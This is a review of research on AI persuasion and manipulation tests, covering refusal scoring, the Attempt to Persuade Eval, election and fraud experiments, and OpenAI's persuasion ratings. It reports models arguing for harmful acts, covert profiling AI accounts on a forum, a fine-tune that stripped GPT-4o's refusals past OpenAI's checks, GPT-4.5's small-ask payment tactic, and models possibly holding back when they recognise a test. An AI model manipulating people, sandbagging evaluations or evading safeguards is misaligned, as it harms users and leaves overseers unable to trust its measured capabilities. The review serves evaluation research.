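MakeMeSay looks more like a rational persuasion test here than like the other two manipulation tests, so tests labeled "manipulation" can behave quite differently from one another.

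When the researchers statistically removed capability from every ranking, the average agreement fell from 0.25 to 0.15. The correlation between the subjective-claim and meat tests, the pair in the worked example, fell from 0.56 to −0.01. So the one thing these two tests seemed to measure fairly well, after correction for random error, was mostly general capability. For the false-claim and meat tests, removing capability raised the correlation from −0.11 to 0.39.

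Dementaviciute and colleagues also cite a large study with human participants in which larger models lost most of their persuasive advantage after adjustment for basic task completion, such as staying on topic. If a test ranks models mostly by capability, a high score adds little to what the developer already knows from ordinary benchmarks.

### When a low score means no

More capable models should be better at defending a falsehood, but Dementaviciute and colleagues found that they were also more likely to decline the task, which may explain the negative correlation for the false-claim test.

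There is no agreed way to score a refusal. Of the seven academic studies behind the nine tests, five don't mention refusals, one treats them as failed attempts and one reports them separately. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave a refusal the same score as an attempt with no effect, which is zero in most tests. Scoring refusals this way describes the model as people can use it. They then repeated the analysis without the refused attempts, which is closer to measuring what the model can do when it complies.

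Models outright refused more than a quarter of attempts in only seven of the 135 combinations of model and test, and six of those seven involved Claude Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Leaving out refused or empty attempts raised the average agreement from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that increase came from Claude Fable 5.1's refusal of every MakeMeSay game. Nearly all the rest came from MakeMePay, where both models refused almost every time.

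Models can also decline without saying so. In the false-claim test, each model is asked to write 1,320 short paragraphs of misleading evidence, one for each combination of 120 questions and 11 persuasion strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost none of these requests outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Counting both kinds of refusal, the share of requests that models declined ranged from 12% (LG's EXAONE 4.0.1 32B) to 84% (Claude Fable 5.1). Models that declined more tended to score lower (correlation −0.81).

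When GPT-5.6 Sol did support the false claim, it convinced the simulated target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. If its corrections convinced nobody of the falsehood, its overall success rate would be about 33% (0.36 × 0.91). A model with the median success rate that declined only 12% of the time would score about 55% and look more dangerous. Removing declined paragraphs raised the test's average correlation with the other seven reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

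The 91% may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because the model accepted about a third of the requests and those may be the ones where the falsehood was easiest to defend. GPT-4.1-mini also both decided which paragraphs supported the claim and played the target that read them, so it may have been more likely to recognise support in paragraphs that it found convincing. A fairer comparison would use only questions and strategies that every model had accepted, and would have a different model sort the paragraphs.

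Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational persuasion tests and among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests. Its success at rational persuasion makes a lack of skill an unlikely explanation for its low manipulation scores. Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore recommend reporting refusals, both direct and indirect, separately from success. A reader who sees only the combined score can't tell whether the model would become dangerous if someone got around its safeguards.

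### Counting attempts

Researchers can also measure willingness separately. The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts*, records whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, give two reasons for this choice. An argument that fails in a test might still work on a vulnerable person outside it, and for the most serious crimes even a low success rate could do great harm.

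APE uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture or human trafficking. The model being tested is instructed to persuade a user of a statement over three rounds of conversation. GPT-4o plays the user, who initially rejects the statement, with a belief between 0 and 20 out of 100. One model identifies refusals, and another labels whether each remaining message attempts to persuade.

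Because of this last label, APE can also detect indirect refusals. For instance, when instructed to argue for using fake profiles to exploit minors, Qwen3-32B instead described how police use such profiles to catch offenders. The judge labeled the reply as making no attempt to persuade. A list of refusal phrases, one of the main ways Dementaviciute and colleagues detected refusals, would probably have missed it.

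Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics. On the 100 plainly harmful ones, GPT-4o tried in 59 cases, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in around 30%, and OpenAI's o3 almost never did. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same 100 acts, it refused every time. It would therefore argue for many crimes that it would not help to plan, so its refusal of one kind of request did not predict its response to a closely related one.

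The judge's labels are accurate enough for these comparisons. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages that excluded obvious refusals, and the judge's labels matched their majority verdict 84% of the time overall and 77% on harmful topics. When the team replaced the judge, GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful topics varied between 56% and 65%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the simulated user, it was between 57% and 74%. But the judge can't measure the strength of an attempt. On a 100-degree scale, it matched the degree GPT-4o had been aiming for only 2% of the time, so APE's main results use a yes-or-no label.

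These rates can change quickly. Kowal and colleagues report that after FAR.AI shared its results with Google, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, an overview of FAR.AI's work, also reports large reductions for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that by February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted to persuade on fewer than 10% of the harmful topics, but Gemini 3 Pro had become more willing. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% when it was set to reason little before answering and about 25% when it was set to reason a lot, whereas this setting made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. A single figure for willingness can therefore mislead, even for one model on one test, unless the developer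 also gives the settings.

APE measures whether a model complies with an order, so it can't show whether the model would manipulate on its own, for example to keep a user talking or to avoid being switched off. The APE paper acknowledges this limit for its category on human control, where the instructions openly tell the model to argue for weakening oversight. It treats willingness to comply as a basic check on safeguards, not a test of hidden aims.

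### Testing a model without its refusals

Developers can study ability more directly by testing a helpful-only model, a version with little or no training to refuse harmful requests. If Anthropic ran MakeMeSay on a helpful-only version of Claude Fable 5.1, the scores would no longer all be zero, and they would be closer to what a criminal could get from the model after disabling its safeguards.

Outside researchers rarely have access to such versions. Robinson and colleagues removed the content filters from the models in their political debates to prevent refusals, but this would have left the models' own training to refuse in place. APE retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using a method that gets past the service's checks. The original model had refused 9% to 39% of the harmful requests, depending on the type of harm, and the retrained one refused at most 2%. Attempt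 rates rose from 48–91% to 93–100%. This shows how easily someone could remove the safeguards, but not how persuasive the retrained model was, because APE doesn't measure whether persuasion succeeds.

Testing a helpful-only model removes only one source of error. If GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for a human victim, changing the version of the persuader won't fix that. Some indirect refusals may also remain. Even the retrained GPT-4o made no attempt to persuade on 5% of the topics about mass murder, although it refused only 2% of them. A developer therefore still needs to check the transcripts for conversations in which the model appeared to comply but didn't try to persuade.

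A helpful-only model may differ from the version with safety mitigations in more than its refusals, because training also affects other behavior. In MakeMePay, for example, o1 got payments slightly less often without its safety mitigations than with them. A developer therefore can't assume that a helpful-only model will score higher on every measure, or that refusals alone explain any gap.

A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Zaman and colleagues did not measure this, and they say the same limitation applies to all research on manipulation by language models. Recognising a test could raise or lower scores, because a model that thinks the conversation is a game may lie more freely than it would to a real customer, while one that expects its developer to be watching may hold back. APE's standard instructions mention a research study on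 persuasion. When the researchers removed that sentence, along with another telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate on harmful topics fell from about 90% to 75%. Because they removed both sentences together, the drop could have come from the weaker pressure to persuade rather than from the test being less obvious.

A helpful-only model can recognise a test as well as any other model. It might also hold back, which would be difficult to detect because a deliberately weak argument looks much like a weak argument that is the model's best attempt. A developer could run the same conversations with and without signs that they are a test and compare the scores. A difference would reveal the problem, but if there were no difference, the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

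### One trait, several or none

Zaman and colleagues think the tests disagree because models have no general tendency to manipulate. The refusal results suggest a rival explanation, that models have a general ability to manipulate, which refusals hide more in some tests than in others.

The false-claim test provides the best evidence that refusals hide an ability. Once the paragraphs in which models declined the task were removed, the capable models moved up and the test began to agree with the others. But across all eight tests, removing refused or empty attempts raised the average correlation only to 0.34. The true effect may be larger, because Dementaviciute and colleagues did not look for indirect refusals in the other tests. Even so, the hidden ability may be general capability rather than a distinct talent for persuasion, since capability explains much of the agreement among the rational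 persuasion tests, which models rarely refuse.

The two explanations can both be partly right, because a model's ability may carry over from one task to another while its willingness depends on the request. GPT-4o refused to help plan crimes that it would argue for. This and GPT-5.5's behaviour in the inbox task suggest that willingness is quite specific to the request.

Training can at least create a tendency that shows up in more than one test. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to show narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian traits. On a separate deception task, these models told an average of 1.44 harmful lies, compared with 1.03 for the original models. The narcissistic models lied most, at 1.62. But researchers created these traits on purpose, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models differ from one another in the same way.

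Evidence for a general trait would look more like the results in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a paper that presents a questionnaire for rating how much a chatbot flatters or gives in to its user. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many answers. They found that three related dimensions fitted the ratings better than one, but also found signs of one overall construct. They confirmed this structure with new participants and different conversations. Eight reliable tests and fifteen models are too few for a comparable analysis of manipulation.

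Safety tests often agree only weakly with one another. Desai and colleagues collected 56 benchmarks, none of which tests persuasion, and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings of 53 models. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed fairly well with one another, but those for safety concepts often didn't. Many of the correlations for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative. Benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared a scoring format than if they were meant to measure the same concept, and shared reliance on AI judges made the most difference.

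Agreement between tests can also mislead, since two persuasion tests might give similar rankings only because they share a judge. Dementaviciute and colleagues used the same judge and simulated target throughout, which should have made their tests agree more, but agreement was still low. They found no clear sign that the way a test is scored affects which other tests it agrees with, though with only eight tests they had little chance of detecting such an effect. Scoring clearly mattered in the debates by Robinson and colleagues, where language models did much worse when scored under formal rules of argument than by human judges.

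Tests may also agree weakly because manipulation is a collection of separate things. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It combines five signs, including pulse and breathing, that don't need to rise and fall together. A baby with a strong pulse may still struggle to breathe, so doctors check both. If manipulation is a similar collection, fraud, emotional pressure and political deception each need their own test, and a low score on one isn't evidence of low scores on the others.

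To decide between these possibilities, developers could give a broad set of manipulation tests to helpful-only versions of many models with similar general capability. If the tests' rankings of the models then correlated at around 0.7, one well-chosen test might be enough to represent the rest. If the rankings still hardly agreed, and the scores were reliable, refusals and capability could not explain the disagreement.

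## Whether short experiments support claims about large-scale harm

Even if a developer's persuasion test used real people, accounted for refusals and agreed well with other tests, its results would still come from conversations of about ten minutes with people who took part for money. Large-scale harm also depends on how many people have such conversations, how long the effects last and what else those people hear. Commentators who treat large shifts of opinion in experiments as a warning about elections do not fully account for these factors, and neither do those who treat small shifts outside the laboratory as reassurance.

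### Large effects in conversation

Much of the evidence for concern comes from two studies led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, participants agreed with the model's position by an average of 9.4 points more, on a 100-point scale, than a control group that had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise agreement by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

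Much of the models' persuasive effect came from the information they gave. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared AI with skilled humans. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a model. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group of persuaders had advanced through a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 ordinary people.

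| Persuader | Shift in points, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Coaching, which let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, reduced the AI's advantage but did not eliminate it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words per message with a 92-second delay, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate fundraising experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21p and professional canvassers raised it by 7p.

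An earlier meta-analysis seems to contradict these findings. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, that advantage would be 0.6 points, with an interval from about −1.4 to 2.8.

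That result offers little reassurance about current models, since it means that AI persuaded about as well as people did. The search for studies ended in May 2025, some of the models were as old as GPT-3, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. The results also varied much more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues found that conversations did better than single messages when they considered several features of the studies together, but they warn that so few comparisons can't support firm conclusions of this kind. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

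### From one conversation to an electorate

A simple calculation shows what else a claim about public opinion needs:

average change = shift per conversation × share of the shift that lasts × share of people who have the conversation

Suppose a conversation shifts people's opinions by 10 points, 40% of the shift lasts, and 1% of the electorate has the conversation. The average opinion across the electorate then moves by 10 × 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.04 points. The table changes one of these invented figures at a time.

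| Change | Shift | Share that lasts | Share reached | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 40% | 1% | 0.04 |
| A more persuasive model | 16 | 40% | 1% | 0.064 |
| Faster fading | 10 | 15% | 1% | 0.015 |
| Wider reach | 10 | 40% | 10% | 0.4 |

A persuasion experiment measures how far a conversation shifts people's views. That shift may have less room to grow than the share of people reached. Hackenburg and colleagues predict that a model trained with ten times the computing power of the largest in 2025 would shift views by only about 1.6 points more. The share of people reached could grow tenfold or more if a popular chatbot started arguing for a position.

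The calculation assumes that people outside experiments respond as participants do, that each person has one conversation, and that nobody argues back. It also treats a small change in everyone's opinion as equivalent to a large change in a few people's.

### How long the effects last

The 40% in the example is close to the finding of Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. David Rand, a senior author of that study, told AFP that even this much persistence is comparatively rare in social science (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025).

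The effect fades much further over a longer period. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining AI effect is hard to explain as participants giving the answer the researchers seemed to want, because they would have little reason to repeat it ten months later. In the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

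Conversations with AI may affect people without making them switch sides. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but did not increase it even when the AI argued for what they already believed.

How long a persuasive effect needs to last depends on the harm. A campaign to change a country's view of immigration needs an effect that lasts for years. A campaign that reaches voters the evening before an election needs the effect to last a day, and a fraudster needs it to last until the victim pays.

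### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Repeated contact might make up for the fading of persuasive effects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people during eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use. They randomly assigned some people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these people then had one openly persuasive conversation.

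Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of the 0.36 shift from the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points are a change in the share of people choosing an answer, so they aren't comparable with the 9.4 points on Hackenburg's opinion scale. If that scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.36 standard deviations would be about 11 points, close to the 9.4. The open conversation therefore seems to have worked about as well as those in other experiments.

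Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their design supports this conclusion better than any short experiment could, at least for a general-purpose chatbot with a hidden political bias. The small effect they found may mean that the hidden arguments were weak, or that people seldom discussed economic policy with their chatbot. Which explanation is right hardly matters for predicting the effect of such a bias in ordinary use, but it matters a great deal when a chatbot raises the subject itself, or when a user returns every night to the same worry about money or health.

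### Who would have these conversations

Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. They evidently found the conversation engaging, though they had already signed up for a paid study. Hackenburg and colleagues describe people's willingness to sustain such discussions outside that setting as a critical bottleneck.

Figures from the 2026 US midterm elections give some idea of its size. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the Democratic firm Vector Political said it had sent more than 3 million AI-powered texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations with voters. On those figures, about 1.2% of texts led to a conversation. Some voters probably received several texts, so the share of people who replied may have been higher. But some of those conversations may have been much shorter than the 14 minutes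 typical of the comparison with debaters.

Dislike of AI campaigning may keep the reply rate low. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them about a political issue. It reports a penalty both for trying to persuade and for using AI. However, research cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People who dislike AI outreach may therefore be less likely to reply, but those who do reply may be just as open to persuasion.

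Reaching people also accounts for much of the cost of persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with ordinary campaigning by considering both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Its estimate, as reported in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), is $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods, including the cost of reaching voters. The saving is useful for a campaign but far smaller than the low cost of generating text might suggest.

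General-purpose chatbots already have the reach that campaign texts lack. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of US adults, depending on the question, had used AI for election information. But these chatbots rarely argue for a side. In the blog's audit, 160 ChatGPT users asked about the midterms from their own accounts, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a vote. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of the user, its answers leaned slightly towards that user's party. Such a lean is more likely to reinforce existing views than to change them.

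*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar divide in an experiment. Models instructed to argue for a side shifted opinion, whereas models that only provided information had no detectable effect. At present, then, the most widely used chatbots mostly don't campaign, which leaves campaigning to chatbots with small audiences. A developer could change this by giving a widely used chatbot new instructions, and Velez and colleagues' experiment is the closest available test of what would happen.

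### Competing messages

Most persuasion experiments expose participants to only one side. In an election, voters also hear from the other side, friends, journalists and advertisers. If two opposing campaigns reached the same voters with equally persuasive chatbots, each chatbot might have a measurable effect in an experiment while the election result barely changed.

A short warning can cancel out the effect of a misleading message. WashU (2026) describes an experiment with 4,293 US voters. Some read an AI-generated article that warned them about a false election claim, while others read about remote work. Everyone then read an article arguing for the claim. Confidence in it rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among those who weren't warned. The warning lowered confidence by 0.55 points compared with no warning, which more than offset that rise. The warning's benefit was smaller a week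 later.

Competition protects people only if they hear the other side. A fraudster's victim may tell nobody about the conversation, and a lonely user may have no one to ask. Even in politics, the two sides may not have equally good systems. The researchers who compared AI with debaters worry that influence could shift to the companies that supply the models, because they decide which positions the models will argue for.

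### Personal stakes and vulnerable people

Participants lose nothing by changing an opinion, and a £1 donation costs them very little. In the political experiments, the closest measure to a serious decision is a stated voting intention. Vanguard reports that in studies during the Canadian and Polish election campaigns, about one in ten respondents switched their intended vote after talking to a chatbot, compared with one in 25 in the US. Rand himself cautioned that people may not vote as they say they intend to.

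Financial experiments offer clearer evidence of harm, because some choices are worse by any standard. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice did not weaken its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but less effectively.

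Although the funds were virtual, this is stronger evidence about financial harm than a shift in support for a policy would be, and it includes a failed safeguard.

None of these experiments recruited people because they were especially vulnerable, for example after a bereavement or an earlier fraud. The study with debaters found that AI's advantage over human persuaders ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points across 49 subgroups. The advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). But all the participants had volunteered for online studies.

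### Whether the influence was manipulative

The 9.4-point average from the 2025 study, like the belief measures in Google's experiments, doesn't distinguish manipulation from fair argument. The models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts, and 81% of their claims were accurate. Telling one model to invent information made its claims less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

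Accuracy fell as models became more persuasive. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when researchers told it to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. People seem poor at noticing false claims. In the study with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied. A long, rapid stream of claims may also leave people less chance to evaluate each one. Some of the persuasion in these experiments may therefore bypass reasoning, but nobody has measured how much.

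Some influence is manipulative whether or not it works. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 34 covert AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments on the ChangeMyView forum over four months. The accounts adopted false identities and tailored replies to each user's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, which they inferred from old posts. The users had chosen to debate, but not with an AI that was profiling them. The experiment therefore involved what El-Sayed and colleagues call a process harm, even if no one changed their mind.

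In the eight-week experiment, the covert approach had only a small effect. The large effect, 21 points, came from the open conversation, so it is evidence about open persuasion rather than manipulation. The comparison doesn't show that concealment makes an argument weaker, though, because the open conversation pursued the topic directly, while the covert approach could use its arguments only when the topic came up.

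### When the average is the wrong measure

An effect that is tiny when averaged over all voters can still decide a close election. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district, and a campaign has the conversation with 5,000 of them. Support for its candidate in that group rises by 10 percentage points, and 40% of the gain lasts until election day, adding 200 votes. If those voters would otherwise have backed the opponent, the margin shifts by 400 votes, enough to reverse a 300-vote defeat. Yet support rises by only 0.2 percentage points across the district, and by 0.0004 percentage points across a country with 500 such districts.

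The same example shows why this would be hard. At one conversation for every 86 texts, the campaign would need to send about 430,000, more than four for every voter in the district. It would also have to know in advance which district would be close, and its opponent would probably be targeting the same voters.

These obstacles don't apply to fraud. Suppose a fraudster's chatbot contacts a million people, 1% reply, and 2% of those who reply lose £5,000 each. The 200 victims lose £1 million in total, although the average loss among everyone contacted is £1. A reply rate that would hinder a political campaign is enough for fraud, and it doesn't matter whether the victims still trust the chatbot a month later. The useful figures are the number of victims and the size of their losses. An average shift of opinion doesn't measure either, because a slight effect on everybody and a ruinous effect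 on a few could produce the same average.

### What an uneventful election can show

Some people expect AI persuasion to have little effect in real settings. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that the laboratory effects are real but thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman means of persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence that they are.

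The 2026 midterms seem to support this view. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Most of the sponsors were Republican, but the Democrats won decisively, as many polls had predicted. Three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Experts warned CNA that some interference may not have come to light yet.

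This is reasonable evidence against a shift of several points across the country. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots, because advertisements and fake accounts don't hold conversations, and a political consultant told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting with conversational systems. Nobody knows what the result would have been without the AI content. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it could not detect the 0.2-point change that decided the invented district.

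Researchers can treat the laboratory results as a warning without claiming that AI has already swung an election. The study with debaters lists limited access to audiences, competing demands on attention and the difficulty of sustaining long conversations as barriers, and the researchers accept that these may slow or even halt the impact of persuasive AI. They add that most of AI's lead over human persuaders had disappeared within months, so its effect on society may depend on how often people talk to it. Sceptics think the barriers will hold for the foreseeable future. The two sides therefore disagree less about what a model can do in a ten-minute conversation than about how many people will have one, with whom and how often, which persuasion tests do not measure.

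## OpenAI's persuasion ratings, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI rated GPT-4o, o1, deep research and GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion, but the evidence behind the rating changed between August 2024 and February 2025. The company measured how political messages affected people's opinions for GPT-4o, but for GPT-4.5 it ran two games in which GPT-4o played the person being persuaded.

### Four levels of persuasive ability

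The ratings come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first plan for tracking catastrophic risks. OpenAI defined these as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely harm or kill many people. Persuasion was one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It covered convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them, including through deception and social engineering (tricking people into doing something against their interests).

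| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed, or a conversation with a random person | Similar to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
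| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Could be a weapon for controlling states or extracting secrets |

The first three levels compare the model with human persuasion. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, whereas a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill with almost no effort. A Medium rating therefore means a model persuades about as well as ordinary people, with much less effort.

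OpenAI committed to releasing only models rated Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, so the boundary between Medium and High mattered most. That boundary was hard to test. A researcher can compare a model's article with an op-ed, but it is much less clear how to compare a model with a country-wide change agent. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

### How GPT-4o's results became one label

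OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports two studies with human participants. The first tested whether GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on selected political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons.

How much those three matter depends on what counted as doing better. If GPT-4o and the writers were equally persuasive, GPT-4o should have come out ahead about six times if any lead counted, but usually not at all if only statistically significant leads counted. OpenAI doesn't specify in its written account which rule it used.

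The second study tested GPT-4o's voice on more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not competitive. Participants listened to an audio clip of GPT-4o or a human, or had a conversation with one of them, and OpenAI measured the effect on hypothetical party preferences. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones.

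OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later and found an effect of 0.8% for GPT-4o's conversations and −0.72% for its clips, a slight shift in the opposite direction. Little persuasion seems to have lasted, but OpenAI reports the immediate effects only as percentages of the human ones, so readers can't calculate what share remained. After the second survey, participants heard clips supporting the other side, to reduce any lasting influence from the study.

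OpenAI had registered its thresholds before seeing the results. By those thresholds, voice rated Low and text "marginally" reached Medium. The company's Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for the other three categories. Because the highest category rating determined the overall rating, GPT-4o was rated Medium risk.

Using the highest result is sensible for a safety decision, since someone misusing a model can choose its most persuasive format. But it makes the label a poor summary of the findings, because a reader who sees only "Medium" won't learn that the voice model was less persuasive than people or that the text model only matched them.

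The Medium rating was reasonable under OpenAI's definition, which only requires a model to match typical human writing. GPT-4o could do that without beating professional writers. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) considers the section relatively strong because readers can trace how the studies led to the label, but warns that the category is likely to reach more readers than its qualifications. OpenAI kept the qualification on its own summary page by calling the score "borderline medium".

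### From human studies to games

OpenAI used four persuasion tests for o1, three for deep research (an agent that searches the web and writes long reports) and two for GPT-4.5. Two of the tests are games, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, which appear in all three system cards with GPT-4o as the target.

| Model | MakeMePay: games with a payment | MakeMePay: share of the money collected | MakeMeSay: games won |
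|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 27% | 4% | About 20% better than GPT-4o |
| Deep research | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | 57% | Less than 21% | 72% |

The differences in payment rates are too large to be due to chance, since OpenAI ran 1,000 games per comparison, but it is less obvious what they show about manipulation. OpenAI (2025) read GPT-4.5's conversations and found that it had developed a strategy of asking for small amounts, such as "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely". Deep research succeeded less often than GPT-4.5 at persuading GPT-4o to pay, but it collected more money. The published figures imply an average payment of about $58 to deep research and less than $37 to GPT-4.5.

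The models rank differently again in the codeword game. Deep research won fewer games than GPT-4o, although it had collected the largest share of the money. GPT-4.5 won the most, and the smaller model o3-mini won 62%. This fits the finding by Dementaviciute and colleagues that tests of manipulation hardly agree with one another.

OpenAI rated all three models Medium, even though one won 24% of codeword games and another won 72%, so the rating can't have depended much on that game.

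OpenAI's *Deep research system card* directly compares models with people only in the ChangeMyView test, where arguments from deep research and the other models tested had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI says it did not see models "performing far better than humans", which it defined as above the 95th percentile. This gives some reason to choose Medium over High, though a good score for a written rebuttal on Reddit is far from evidence about influence on a country.

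GPT-4.5's card has no ChangeMyView score. OpenAI had defined Medium and High by comparison with human persuaders, but neither of the two remaining tests includes one. GPT-4.5's 72% success rate against GPT-4o does not show whether it is closer to an op-ed writer or to someone who could swing an election. The rating may have been correct, but the published persuasion tests were not enough on their own to support it.

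### OpenAI's interpretations and caveats

OpenAI's main argument about risk in the deep research card is that the model is slow, expensive and subject to tight usage limits, which makes it "ill-suited to scaled persuasion campaigns". Someone running such a campaign would probably prefer a cheaper, faster model. The argument is sensible, and it addresses who would use the model and for what, which the games can't show. But it concerns the conditions of release rather than persuasive ability, so it would have to change if deep research became cheap.

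In a shorter summary for GPT-4.5, OpenAI wrote that the model showed "state-of-the-art performance on our contextual persuasion evals", which accurately describes its scores in the two games. OpenAI goes further in the card's introduction, reporting that its tests did not find "any significant increase in safety risk" compared with existing models.

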